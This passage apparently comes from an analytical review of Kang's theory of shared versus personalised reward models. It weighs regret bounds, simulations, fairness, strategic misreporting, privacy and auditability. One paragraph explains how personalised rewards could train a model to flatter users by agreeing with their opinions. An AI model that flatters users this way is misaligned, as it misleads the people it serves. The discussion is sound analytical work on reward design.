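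Kang's other assumptions are also strong. Choices must follow the logistic model, or its extension to more than two options, and the features must have the assumed form. For every user and almost every prompt, the best answer must beat all others by at least a fixed amount. Kang defends this requirement by arguing that near-ties are ambiguous to people anyway. The set of possible rewards must also be closed and bounded in a technical sense.

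The theory's diversity condition also seems to follow from its other assumptions. A lemma in Kang's appendix uses only the assumptions about the size of the gap and the set of possible rewards to show that any set of features and weights that causes substantial regret must also predict the users' choices measurably worse than the true set does. An earlier theorem in the appendix proves, under the same assumptions, that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition. The condition would then always hold, so the case with ever-growing regret could never arise within the model. Diversity would affect how large the fixed limit on regret is, but not whether there is one. That could still matter a great deal in practice, as the 100-fold difference between squared errors of 1 and 0.01 suggests.

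The simulations don't settle whether a shared reward is a safe place to start, because all of them use diverse users. In three runs, each with ten users, ten features and 400,000 rounds, regret came mostly early and then nearly stopped, as the theory predicts. But the last mistakes came after about 103,000, 380,000 and 225,000 rounds, so even the fastest run took more than 10,000 answers per user. Kang also checks diversity with a different measure from the one in the theorem. It subtracts the users' average weights first, so it would be zero for users who agree completely, although they needn't violate the theorem's condition. A run that starts with nearly identical users and then adds a different one would be more informative.

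### Reasons other than accuracy

Fairness would matter even if the developer knew everyone's weights exactly, and it can favour either shared or personal rewards. A shared reward treats everyone by the same rule, but in the Pell Grant example that rule fails the students who depend on the information. Personal rewards could help those students if the system learned what they needed. But personal rewards could also widen the gap between users, because the system would estimate frequent users' weights more accurately and therefore serve them better.

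Shared rewards also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voters can gain by doing this under the Borda count. Someone who slightly prefers X to Y can rank Y last, below options they like less, to lower its average score for everybody. With a purely personal reward, a false answer changes only what that person gets.

A shared reward is better for privacy because a developer can train it on anonymous choices. Personal weights require a record of what each individual prefers, which can be sensitive on political or medical questions. Group rewards require less personal data, because the system can store a group label and discard the answers.

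Flattery is another risk of personalisation. If someone tends to choose answers that agree with their opinions, a reward fitted to those choices will favour agreeing with them. Pooling many people's choices cancels out some of this, because people with opposite opinions pull the shared reward in opposite directions, but it doesn't remove the liking for praise that nearly everyone has.

One reward is also easier to audit. A developer can test it, or each of five group rewards, on a fixed set of dangerous requests before release. With a separate reward for every user, the developer has to automate that test and repeat it whenever someone's weights change.
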